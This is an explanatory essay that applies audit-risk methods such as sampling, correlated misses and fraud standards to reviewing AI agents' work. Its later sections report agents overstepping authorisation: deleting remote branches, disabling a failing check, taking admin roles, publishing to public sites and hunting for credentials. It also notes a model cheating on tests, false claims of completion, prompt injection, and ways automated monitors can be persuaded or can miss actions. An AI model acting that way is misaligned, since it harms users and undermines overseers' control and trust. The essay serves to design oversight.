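The 429 selections support a conclusion only if none of them contains an error. Suppose one is an entry for a purchase that never happened. Each selected dollar represents an interval of $23,310, so the projected error is $23,310, even if the entry was for only $400. A single $400 entry was unlikely to be selected, so there may well be many more like it, and the projection allows for them.

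| Invented entries found | Projected error | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $70,000 |
| 1 | $23,000 | $111,000 |
| 2 | $47,000 | $147,000 |

With one invented entry, the upper limit exceeds both performance materiality and the $100,000 materiality threshold. If the entry was real but recorded at twice its proper amount, the limit is about $90,000. The ledger may still be fine, but the reviewer can no longer say so with 95% confidence.

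The reviewer could select more dollars, and about 249 further selections without another error would bring the upper limit back to $70,000. But having the option of extending the sample raises the chance of accepting a bad ledger. If exactly 0.7% of the dollars are wrong, the chance of accepting the ledger at either stage is 7.5%, rather than the planned 5%. A reviewer who wants this option has to plan for it from the start.

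Putting the usual bell-curve margin around the sample's average error is also risky. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* points out that errors in both elections and accounts are mostly zero or small but occasionally large, which can make such approximations very inaccurate. A clean sample of 100 entries would give an average error of zero and a margin of zero, wrongly implying that the whole ledger is free of errors.

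### What a clean sample proves

The formula can also be solved for the error rate. If n randomly chosen items contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents carry out a meta-analysis of 420 papers on people working with AI. The agents found the papers, decided which qualified, and extracted 1,955 measurements of how much AI helped or hindered. Another agent, built on a model from a different company, then checked the extracted numbers from a random sample of 30 papers. It found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

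If all 30 checked papers are clean, the upper limit on the share of faulty papers is 9.5%, so up to about 40 of the 420 papers could contain a wrong number even if the checking agent missed nothing. If it catches only 70% of faulty papers, the limit rises to nearly 14%. Counting measurements instead of papers would make the result look better, since 30 papers hold about 140 measurements on average. But errors within a paper may not be independent, because an agent that misreads one table may get several measurements wrong.

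An error rate of 10% might not change the main finding. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 49 of 451 experiments as outliers, the average benefit of adding AI to human work fell from 0.53 to 0.45 standard deviations, which is still a clear benefit. Errors that all ran in the same direction could distort the finding more. Anyone who wants to use the number from a particular paper should look it up in that paper. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage, but they call this a sanity check and say larger independent audits are needed.

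### Checking the risky items more often

A reviewer who knows which items are risky will want to check more of them. This finds more errors, but it distorts the estimate of how many remain unless the reviewer corrects for the uneven sampling.

The simplest correction is *stratification*, in which the reviewer divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose a risk score flags 200 of 1,000 deliverables. The reviewer checks 40 flagged ones and finds 12 faulty, then checks 40 of the other 800 and finds 2. The flagged group is a fifth of the total, so the estimated fault rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. Pooling the two samples would give 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, which is too high because flagged items make up half the sample.

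The unflagged group still needs attention. Two faults in 40 deliverables are compatible with a true fault rate of 0.6% to 17%, so that group could contain between 5 and 135 faulty deliverables.

Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose most of their cases by judgment, but keep a portion random or stratified across teams. After a first look, an auditor may drop a case if the people seem to understand the work, unless it belongs to the random portion. Dropping cases from that portion would tend to remove the reassuring ones and make the measured failure rate too high.

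A finer method gives each item its own chance of selection. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who has an AI system that predicts how wrong each transaction is, but who doesn't know how accurate it will be on a new company's records. The aim is to estimate the misstated share of the total value by checking as few transactions as possible.

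One method starts by drawing transactions in proportion to value, as in monetary-unit sampling. If the predictions of error are reliable, the auditor can draw in proportion to value multiplied by predicted error. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor then divides each result by the factor by which the prediction changed the transaction's chance of selection. If the prediction made a transaction four times as likely to be drawn, an error in it counts a quarter as much.

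This method goes wrong if the AI is badly mistaken. If the AI rates a false transaction as almost certainly sound and cuts the transaction's chance of selection to a hundredth, the auditor will probably never check it. If the auditor does check it, its error counts a hundred times. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only when the auditor knows how far off the predictions can be.

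Otherwise, the auditor draws transactions by value alone and uses the predictions afterwards to adjust the estimate. If the transactions drawn so far have higher predicted errors than average, the sample has probably overstated the problem, and the method lowers the estimate. The adjustment depends on how well the predictions have matched the errors found so far, so useless predictions lose influence as checking continues. The adjustment averages zero, so poor predictions don't bias the result.

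The method also allows for repeated looks at the results. At 95% confidence, there is at most a 5% chance that the true figure ever falls outside the stated range, however many times the auditor looks. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the range is narrow enough, or keep sampling after a surprising result.

In their simulations, drawing transactions by value required fewer checks than giving each an equal chance, and accurate predictions reduced the number further. Most of the reported simulations stopped when the range was five percentage points wide. For the $10 million ledger, that would be $500,000, or seven times performance materiality. A reviewer of that ledger would need a much narrower range and more checks, so the simulated reductions may not carry over. PricewaterhouseCoopers, a large accounting firm, helped fund the research.

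### Audits that pay for themselves

Random checks take up time that automation is supposed to save. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies this trade-off using records of past transactions, including online payments and card purchases. A model scores each transaction for fraud. Software may approve the low-scoring ones automatically, but only while random audits show that fraud among them stays below a limit. Analysts decide the rest.

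For the online payments, with a fraud limit of 2% and audit results that arrived three days late, the total share of transactions that people had to review was:

| Share audited at random | Total share reviewed by people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Auditing 5% produced too little evidence, so more transactions stayed with the analysts. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. On one day in the study, the software approved 2,777 of 3,267 transactions and analysts decided the other 490. The analysts also audited 308 of the approved transactions, for 798 reviews in all. The software was allowed to approve transactions automatically based on 6,643 earlier audits, which had found 85 frauds (1.3%) and put the upper limit on the fraud rate at 1.9%.

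Ten percent is not a general rule, since 20% was the best of the four audit rates for the card purchases when there was no delay. Deng simulated the audits on old data and counted reviews without measuring how long they took. Agent work probably has a low point in the middle too, but a team would have to find where it falls for its own work.

When audit results arrive late, the available evidence is older. With 10% of the card purchases audited, the evidence was good enough to allow automation 25.4% of the time when results came immediately, but 2.9% of the time when they came seven hours late. Deng proves that past audits alone can't establish the current error rate, because the rate may have changed since. Estimating it from past audits also requires assuming a maximum rate of change.

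Allowing for a rise in an agent's error rate since it was audited can greatly increase the number of audits needed. Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. If the rate hasn't changed, 149 clean audits are enough. If it may have risen by one percentage point, the old audits must show that it was below 1%, which takes 299 clean audits. If it may have risen by two points, no number of old audits is enough. Errors in agent work may take weeks to surface, and a new model can replace the old one in the meantime, so a team has good reason to prefer checks that give results the same day.

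It also matters whether reviewers count items or money. In Deng's card data, fraud's share of approved value was about three times its share of approved transactions.

### Checking everything by machine

If software can check all 2,000 entries, sampling risk disappears, but nonsampling risk remains.

Suppose an agent has entered 40 wrong amounts and posted 20 other entries to the wrong account. Software that compares every amount with its invoice finds all 40 wrong amounts but none of the 20 wrong accounts, however often it runs. A person who carefully checks 100 random entries has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong account. The sample is worth taking even after the software has checked every amount, because the person can notice errors that the software doesn't check for.

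US auditors now have rules for such checks. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Certain Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures*, which the SEC approved in August 2024, apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) includes the PCAOB's reasoning. Auditors may test all items, specific items or a sample. When software flags items, the auditor has to determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls.

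Software may flag hundreds of items, and the PCAOB lets auditors decide how to investigate them. Auditors can sometimes examine items with a common explanation as a group, such as invoices that differ from their payments because of exchange rates. An auditor who tests only specific items must also consider whether the remaining items could reasonably contain a material misstatement and, if so, test those too.

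Some commenters asked whether testing every item in a population and flagging none is sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to say, because circumstances vary too much. It gave the example of software that compares the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Both figures come from the company, so the auditor may still need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments. Likewise, if an agent wrote both a ledger and the summary that the software compares with it, a perfect match is weak evidence that either is correct.

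The international standards may move in a similar direction. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the proposals encourage auditors to use technology but require them to evaluate whether the underlying information is reliable, whereas the current standard only has them consider its reliability. IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* is open for comment until December 15, 2026.

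### A single deliverable

Sampling works because the items checked resemble the items left unchecked. Many deliverables can't be divided into items that resemble each other in this way. In a 500-line program, one wrong line can make every result wrong, and reading the other 499 won't reveal it. A reviewer who reads 50 random lines has a 10% chance of reading the wrong one, and would have to read 450 for a 90% chance. A reviewer who does read the wrong line may still miss the error if seeing it requires comparing that line with one they skipped.

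Some parts of a deliverable can still form a population. If a report has 80 citations and the reviewer checks 20 at random and finds no errors, up to nine of the 80 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for misspelled author names, but a single invented source can be material, so the reviewer should check that all 80 sources exist. Software can mostly do this.

To check the report's conclusion, the reviewer has to choose items by their importance. In the bakery example, that means recalculating the expected profit and reading the lease rather than drawing twenty sentences at random. Finding no errors in a sample of the agent's earlier reports would lower the estimate of inherent risk for this one, but it wouldn't show whether the agent read this lease correctly.

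## Errors that share a cause

If an agent misreads a discount rule, its own tests can miss the error, and so can a reviewer who learned the rule from the agent's summary. Multiplying the risks as if they were independent makes such a review look much safer than it is.

### What the multiplication assumes

The audit formula's product of risks is exact, however closely the checks are related, if each risk is conditional on the failures before it. Control risk must be the chance that the checks miss an error when there is one, and detection risk must be the chance that the reviewer misses an error that the checks have already missed.

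Teams are more likely to measure a reviewer's miss rate over all kinds of errors, including those the tests would have stopped. That rate is correct in the formula only if the misses are *independent*, meaning the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that got past the tests than any other error.

Suppose the tests and the reviewer each miss 20 of 100 known errors. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses 4 of the 20 errors that got past the tests, so 4% get past both. In general:

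P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The last column below assumes that 30% of the agent's changes start out materially wrong:

| Correlation | Errors that get past both | Reviewer's miss rate on errors the tests missed | Audit risk |
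|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 6.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the true audit risk is three times what the team would calculate from the unconditional rates. At a correlation of 1, the reviewer catches nothing that the tests missed.

Two checks' misses can be correlated even if neither check influences the other, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are hard, and each check misses 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. Each then misses 20 errors. Even if the checks' misses are independent among the hard errors and among the easy ones, both checks will miss about 13 of the 100, and the correlation between their misses will be 0.56.

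### What auditors do about it

Prinsloo lists the lack of independence among the main criticisms of the audit formula. This criticism confuses whether a company's inherent risk and control risk are linked with whether auditors' assessments of them are linked.

Inherent risk and control risk are likely to be linked. If a control misses 10% of errors, a single material error in a set of accounts has a 10% chance of getting through. With five material errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%, although the control is no worse. Some controls, such as a form that rejects negative prices, also prevent errors from arising. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, point out that the formula leaves out this preventive effect. Someone who lowers their estimates of both inherent risk and control risk because of the same form counts its protection twice.

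Messier and Austen gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases that varied four inherent risk factors and the results of control tests. Those who assessed inherent risk as higher also tended to assess control risk as higher. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, in *The Audit Risk Model* (2000), asked experienced auditors to assess the risks one after another, and found that each assessment depended substantially on the one before. They conclude in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) that auditors can make the conditional assessments the formula needs, so auditors don't have to set inherent risk at the maximum as a precaution.

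KPMG Peat Marwick required its auditors to record inherent risk and control risk for each assertion. About 5,000 assessments from 215 of its audits showed no significant association between the two. But the auditors had set control risk at the maximum in most cases, probably to save time, so it varied too little to correlate much with inherent risk.

The experiments are reasonable evidence that auditors don't treat the two risks as separate, but not that they adjusted by the right amount. An auditor who dislikes a client may rate everything about it as risky, which would also produce a correlation. Measuring how often two checks miss the same error requires cases where someone knows the right answer.

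### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran that kind of test forty years ago. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three cases in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every program on the same million cases. All the programs were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed in 1,255 of the cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed.

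About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, some students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared failures occurred across both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If testing does this, a reviewer should expect errors that survive an automated check to be more likely than other errors to get past other checks too.

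Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, have since repeated it with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

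Using a different agent system reduced shared failures only modestly. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. The experiment covers one task, with one program from each combination, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

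### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies.

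The 60% leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate. Suppose one model checks another's answers against its own, and is also wrong on half of the questions the other got wrong. If their answers match on 60% of the questions both got wrong, the checker approves 30% of the other model's wrong answers, compared with 17% if the matches were random.

A judge may also favour models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate when both were checked against the true answers. Across all nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher marks, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

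These models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.

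*PROBE* (2026) is closer to a reviewer's work because it measures which known bugs agents find in code. GPT-5.6 Luna searched for these bugs nine times. Another model found 87% of the bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those that Luna never found. If the two models' findings had been unrelated within each category of bug, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. A team that adds another model after nine Luna searches can therefore expect it to find about one in twenty of the remaining bugs rather than one in seven.

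Agreement can also be misleading when models forecast whether a task will succeed. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, three models agreed on 87% of their forecasts before the work began, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. This may reflect shared optimism more than shared blind spots, since all three models were overconfident. When the models looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed less often, on 44% of the tasks, but a larger share of those agreements, 38%, were correct.

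### When one rule spoils a batch

Shared causes also affect sampling. When an agent gets every invoice from one supplier wrong, a reviewer who checks ten of them learns little from the last nine.

The *design effect* measures this loss:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items the reviewer checks from each group, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Suppose a reviewer picks 20 suppliers at random, checks ten invoices from each, and finds no errors in the 200 invoices:

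| Correlation within a supplier | Design effect | Equivalent independent invoices | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 | 13.9% |

The limits are approximate, but the last row is easy to verify. If each supplier's invoices are either all right or all wrong, the reviewer has effectively sampled 20 suppliers.

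The loss comes from picking invoices in groups. If the reviewer instead picks 200 invoices at random from the whole ledger, the estimate of the overall error rate is sound even if the errors all come from one supplier. Prove AI, a company that sells software for auditing AI, therefore goes too far in arguing that ordinary sampling arithmetic fails when errors cluster. But the overall rate doesn't show where the errors are, or whether next month's invoices will include more errors from the same supplier.

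A random sample is also a poor way to find a small cluster of errors. Suppose 40 of 40,000 invoices come from a supplier whose layout the agent always misreads. A random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 400 has a 33% chance. If the ledger covers 400 suppliers, a reviewer who checks one invoice from each also makes 400 checks, but is certain to include one that the agent misread. Reviewers can select invoices by other likely causes in the same way. If the agent's model changed on 12 March, the reviewer should check some invoices from before and after that date.

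### One error can expose the rest

When errors cluster, looking for the cause of one error can be more useful than enlarging the sample. In Prove AI's example, a reviewer samples 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three bad ones, a 1.5% error rate that projects to about 600 bad invoices in total. Another 200 random checks would probably find about three more. But if the first three all came from one supplier's layout, the reviewer can check that supplier's invoices and perhaps find nearly all 600 in an afternoon. Similarly, a search for doubled discounts could find all forty errors in the earlier ledger.

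The reviewer still has to confirm the cause. If it is the layout, correcting the layout rule and rerunning the three invoices should fix them, and other invoices with that layout should contain the same error. If only half of those other invoices do, the layout alone doesn't explain the error. Finding the cause also doesn't show that the other suppliers' invoices are correct. If the sample included 197 of their invoices and all were right, up to 1.5% of the rest could still be wrong, which is again about 600 invoices.

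The shared cause may be the check itself. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes building tests for agents that revive old software. The researchers found 28 defects in their own checking software, 24 of which caused it to reject good work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. Three investigations began when they noticed different attempts failing in the same way. A team lead who sees ten code changes fail the same test should therefore read the test before sending them back.

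### Making checks less alike

Using a different model is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. The voting results with coding agents suggest that it helps against mistakes peculiar to one model, but it helps much less against mistakes that most models make. Disagreement between models is probably more useful than their majority answer. A team can have a person review every deliverable on which two models disagree and continue to sample the ones on which they agree.

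More AI review also produces more false alarms. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that no model reviewed code reliably. Lenient models accepted most of the wrong code, while strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a missed error.

The argument for giving the checker different *evidence* is stronger. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that an AI reviewer that sees only the code can compare the code only with itself, and the share of errors that both the reviewer and the code's author miss may be close to the share that either misses alone. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) similarly argues that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's misunderstanding, for example by reading its code or explanation. It is still an open question whether a fresh start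 is enough or the second agent also needs a different model.

AI reviewers don't always use the evidence they could get. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, and that they rarely ran the code. In one case, Claude Opus 5 judged the rest of the file against the faulty line, which it took to be correct. Running the code, or comparing its results with prices the shop owner worked out by hand, wouldn't depend on that line being right. The results don't show how many more bugs these checks would have caught, but requiring them seems to take little effort.

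People do seem to find different errors than models do. In *PROBE*, for a typical type of bug, the findings of different GPT-5.6 Luna runs overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the bugs that human maintainers had found. This is the best evidence here for keeping a human check, but it doesn't mean that human misses are independent of the tests' misses. Misunderstandings of the rules are hard for both to catch, and the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures caught only 31% of such errors.

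Even with these remedies, a team still has to measure the reviewer's miss rate on errors that the earlier checks are known to have missed, because that is the number the formula needs. Suppose a team seeds a reviewer's work with 40 past changes that passed the tests and later turned out to be faulty. If the reviewer misses 24, the conditional miss rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 75%. This interval excludes the 20% that the team would have assumed from errors of all kinds.

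The 40 changes should have different causes, because 40 changes that stem from the same misunderstanding count as only one case. The measured rate is probably too low, as with any errors seeded from past work.

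## Work that is always checked

Under the audit formula, a reviewer can skip work whose estimated risk is low enough. Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database makes a material error in 2% of its runs, and the team has shown that an automated check stops half of those errors. That leaves material errors in 1% of runs, well under a 5% target, so no review is needed under the formula. But if one possible error is deleting every customer record, most people would want somebody to look first. Auditors have rules for such cases, some of which apply however low they estimate the risk to be.

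### Significant risks

ISA 315 has auditors place each inherent risk on a spectrum. XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, says the position depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. A risk close to the upper end is a *significant risk*, and so is any risk that another standard designates as one. The database job could qualify because the possible loss is large, even though it is unlikely. There is no fixed cut-off, and Audit Assistant, a software company, quotes the standard's guidance that the upper end differs from one company to another.

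For a significant risk, the auditor must identify the company's controls over it, evaluate their design and confirm that the company has put them in place. ISA 330 also requires work aimed specifically at that risk. An auditor who wants to rely on a control must test it in the current year. If the auditor doesn't test controls, the work must include examining individual items, not just analytical procedures. For the database job, a reviewer following these rules couldn't rely on last year's test of the backup or check only that the number of records looks about right.

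### Revenue and management override

Auditors can't freely choose which risks count as significant. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires them to treat every assessed risk of material misstatement due to fraud as significant, and to start from two assumptions about where fraud might be.

One assumption is that there is a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue. The auditor works out which kinds of revenue the risk affects. The auditor can also conclude that the assumption doesn't apply, but has to record the reasons. For example, it might not apply to a company whose only income is a fixed rent from one tenant. According to the IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), a fact sheet on the revision, the new wording puts less emphasis on rebutting the assumption and stresses how limited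 the circumstances for doing so are.

The other assumption is that managers may override the company's controls, for example by having someone post a fictitious entry. Auditors can't rebut this one. The IAASB considers the risk present in every company, and whatever the auditor thinks of the managers, three kinds of test are compulsory:

- *Journal entries.* The auditor asks staff about unusual entries, gets evidence that the list of entries is complete, tests some made at the end of the period, and decides whether to test others from earlier in the year.
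- *Estimates.* The auditor looks back at how earlier estimates turned out. If there are signs of bias, the auditor reevaluates the current estimates as a whole.
- *Unusual transactions.* The auditor considers whether the business reason for a significant transaction makes sense, or whether its purpose may be to mislead investors or hide a theft.

The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For companies that report on a calendar year, the 2027 audit will be the first under the new rules. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 240* has the same effective date. The IAASB also warns that accounts may be more susceptible to bias and fraud where complex software, including AI, calculates and initiates the entries.

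### Errors and deception

An auditor who studies the work can predict roughly where a tired clerk will make mistakes, because they happen wherever the work is difficult. But someone hiding a theft can study the auditor and choose a place that looks safe. In *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities*, Shibano (1990) calls the risk from accidental errors *nonstrategic* audit risk and the risk from intentional ones *strategic* audit risk. In the strategic case, the auditor and the client each respond to what the other may do.

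A simple example shows the difference. An auditor has time to count the stock in one of a company's two storerooms. The north storeroom is busier and has 80% of the accidental errors. A manager who is stealing stock knows how the auditor chooses, and steals from whichever storeroom the auditor is less likely to count. If a count always finds what is wrong, the results are:

| Chance that the auditor counts the north storeroom | Accidental errors found | Thefts found |
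|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Following the risk estimate exactly is the best way to catch accidents, but it doesn't help catch the manager's thefts. Choosing at random catches half the thefts but misses more accidents. This may be why the IAASB requires only "an element of unpredictability" in the auditor's response to fraud risks, rather than fully random selection.

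The example may be unrealistic, because a real manager may not know the odds. *Discussion of Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990) similarly questions the fixed payoffs in Shibano's model and his assumptions about what each side knows. It suggests that the results would change if the auditor could choose the sample size or sample in stages. But the general point that a predictable test is easy to avoid doesn't depend on those details.

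Repeating the same test on more items often doesn't help either. Suppose an employee invents a supplier and pays it $4,000 a month, knowing that the auditor only looks at payments above $5,000. The auditor could check twice as many large payments and still miss the fraud. Comparing suppliers' bank accounts with employees' would expose it whatever the size of the payments, if the employee used their own account.

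It is less clear that agents need this treatment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action. The agent may show more initiative than the user wanted, misjudge what the action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, or pursue a goal of its own. The first two are closer to accidents than to fraud, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't currently see the last in practice.

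But an attacker is strategic even if the agent isn't, and will prefer whatever the team doesn't check. Training that rewards an agent for passing tests may produce a similar pattern without anyone intending it, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests. A team can therefore decide that some agent actions always need a check without first settling whether agents have intentions.

### Five kinds of agent action

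A reasonable list of agent work that should always be checked has five entries. The supporting incidents come mostly from one developer, Anthropic, which keeps an internal log of agents exceeding what users authorised. They show that such incidents happen, but not how often.

**Irreversible actions** belong on the list because a later review can't undo them. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another incident, in which an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

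Such actions seem rare enough to check individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 *tool calls*, the steps in which an agent runs a command or uses other software. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 5,000 tool calls a week would make about 40 irreversible ones. Reviewing each of those for five minutes would take a little over three hours, whereas reviewing every call for ten seconds would take nearly fourteen.

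The 0.8% is a rough guide because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo most edits. An agent that only answers customers' emails would have a much higher share.

**Changes to tests, permissions or logs** are the nearest equivalent of management override. The IAASB lists altering reports that would reveal improper activity as one way managers override controls. When a check failed before a software release, one agent tried again with the check turned off. Another was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. Such a change can be worse than an ordinary error because it makes later checks less reliable.

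**Messages, files and payments to outsiders** leave the team's control once the agent sends them. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public website. There is less evidence about payments, but a wrong payment to a stranger is hard to recover. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineer lets the agent code without asking for approval, except on work that touches other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each item himself.

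**Using credentials that were not provided for the task** can let an agent bypass the limits on what it may do. One agent that had trouble logging in searched for other access keys instead of asking for permission. If an agent uses an engineer's key, its actions may be logged under the engineer's name. A reviewer who reads only the finished deliverable would see nothing wrong.

The case for always checking **claims of completion that nothing else confirms** has the weakest evidence from incidents and the strongest support from auditing practice. According to the IAASB, asking managers about fraud is unlikely to produce useful information about fraud by the managers themselves. An agent's statement that it compared two files has the same weakness if the agent left no trace of the comparison. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated checker so that the agent can't talk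 the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's tool calls, the checker did worse at spotting when the agent overstepped. Human reviewers may be open to the same kind of persuasion, though the test didn't involve them.

A false claim also casts doubt on the agent's other work. Auditors who find a misstatement due to fraud have to reconsider what management told them earlier and the evidence they have already collected. If an agent falsely reports running a check, the reviewer should go back to its other unconfirmed claims, including those in accepted deliverables.

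Some errors, such as an invented court quotation, are material by nature, but most of these occur in deliverables. This list mainly covers actions, which a reviewer can often identify before knowing whether anything is wrong.

### Tiers and approval rules

Companies that supply agents already use such schemes. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, and medium-risk actions while an operator is kept aware of them. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval first.

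AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets a stricter baseline. Agents may read without approval, but even low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external communications need stricter approval. Under this baseline, a coding agent that edits 300 files a day would generate 300 review requests for low-risk edits alone. The same guidance warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", so a team that uses coding agents would do better with the three tiers.

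AWS also wants fixed rules, not a language model, to determine an action's final tier, because text that the agent reads could cause a model to classify a dangerous action as harmless. Anthropic does use a model for this in Claude Code, its coding agent, but doesn't show the model most of that text.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic said that in this mode the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A second model examines most other actions and applies more than twenty rules against behavior such as destroying or leaking data, disabling logs, searching for credentials and bypassing review.

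These rules match the first four entries on the list fairly well, except that a project's tests are usually files inside the project, so the agent can change them without triggering the check. Anthropic allows such edits because people can review them later through version control, the software that records every change to the code, but this reason is sound only if somebody does review them.

### Routine approval

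The obvious objection to compulsory checks is that people will stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's figures are good evidence for this. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

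In an experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The results also show that routine approval adds little to an automated check. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers blocked 6 of those 116, or 5%. Adding the testers after auto mode would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

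Anthropic sells the product that did well, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Auto mode's miss rate also depends on the test. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

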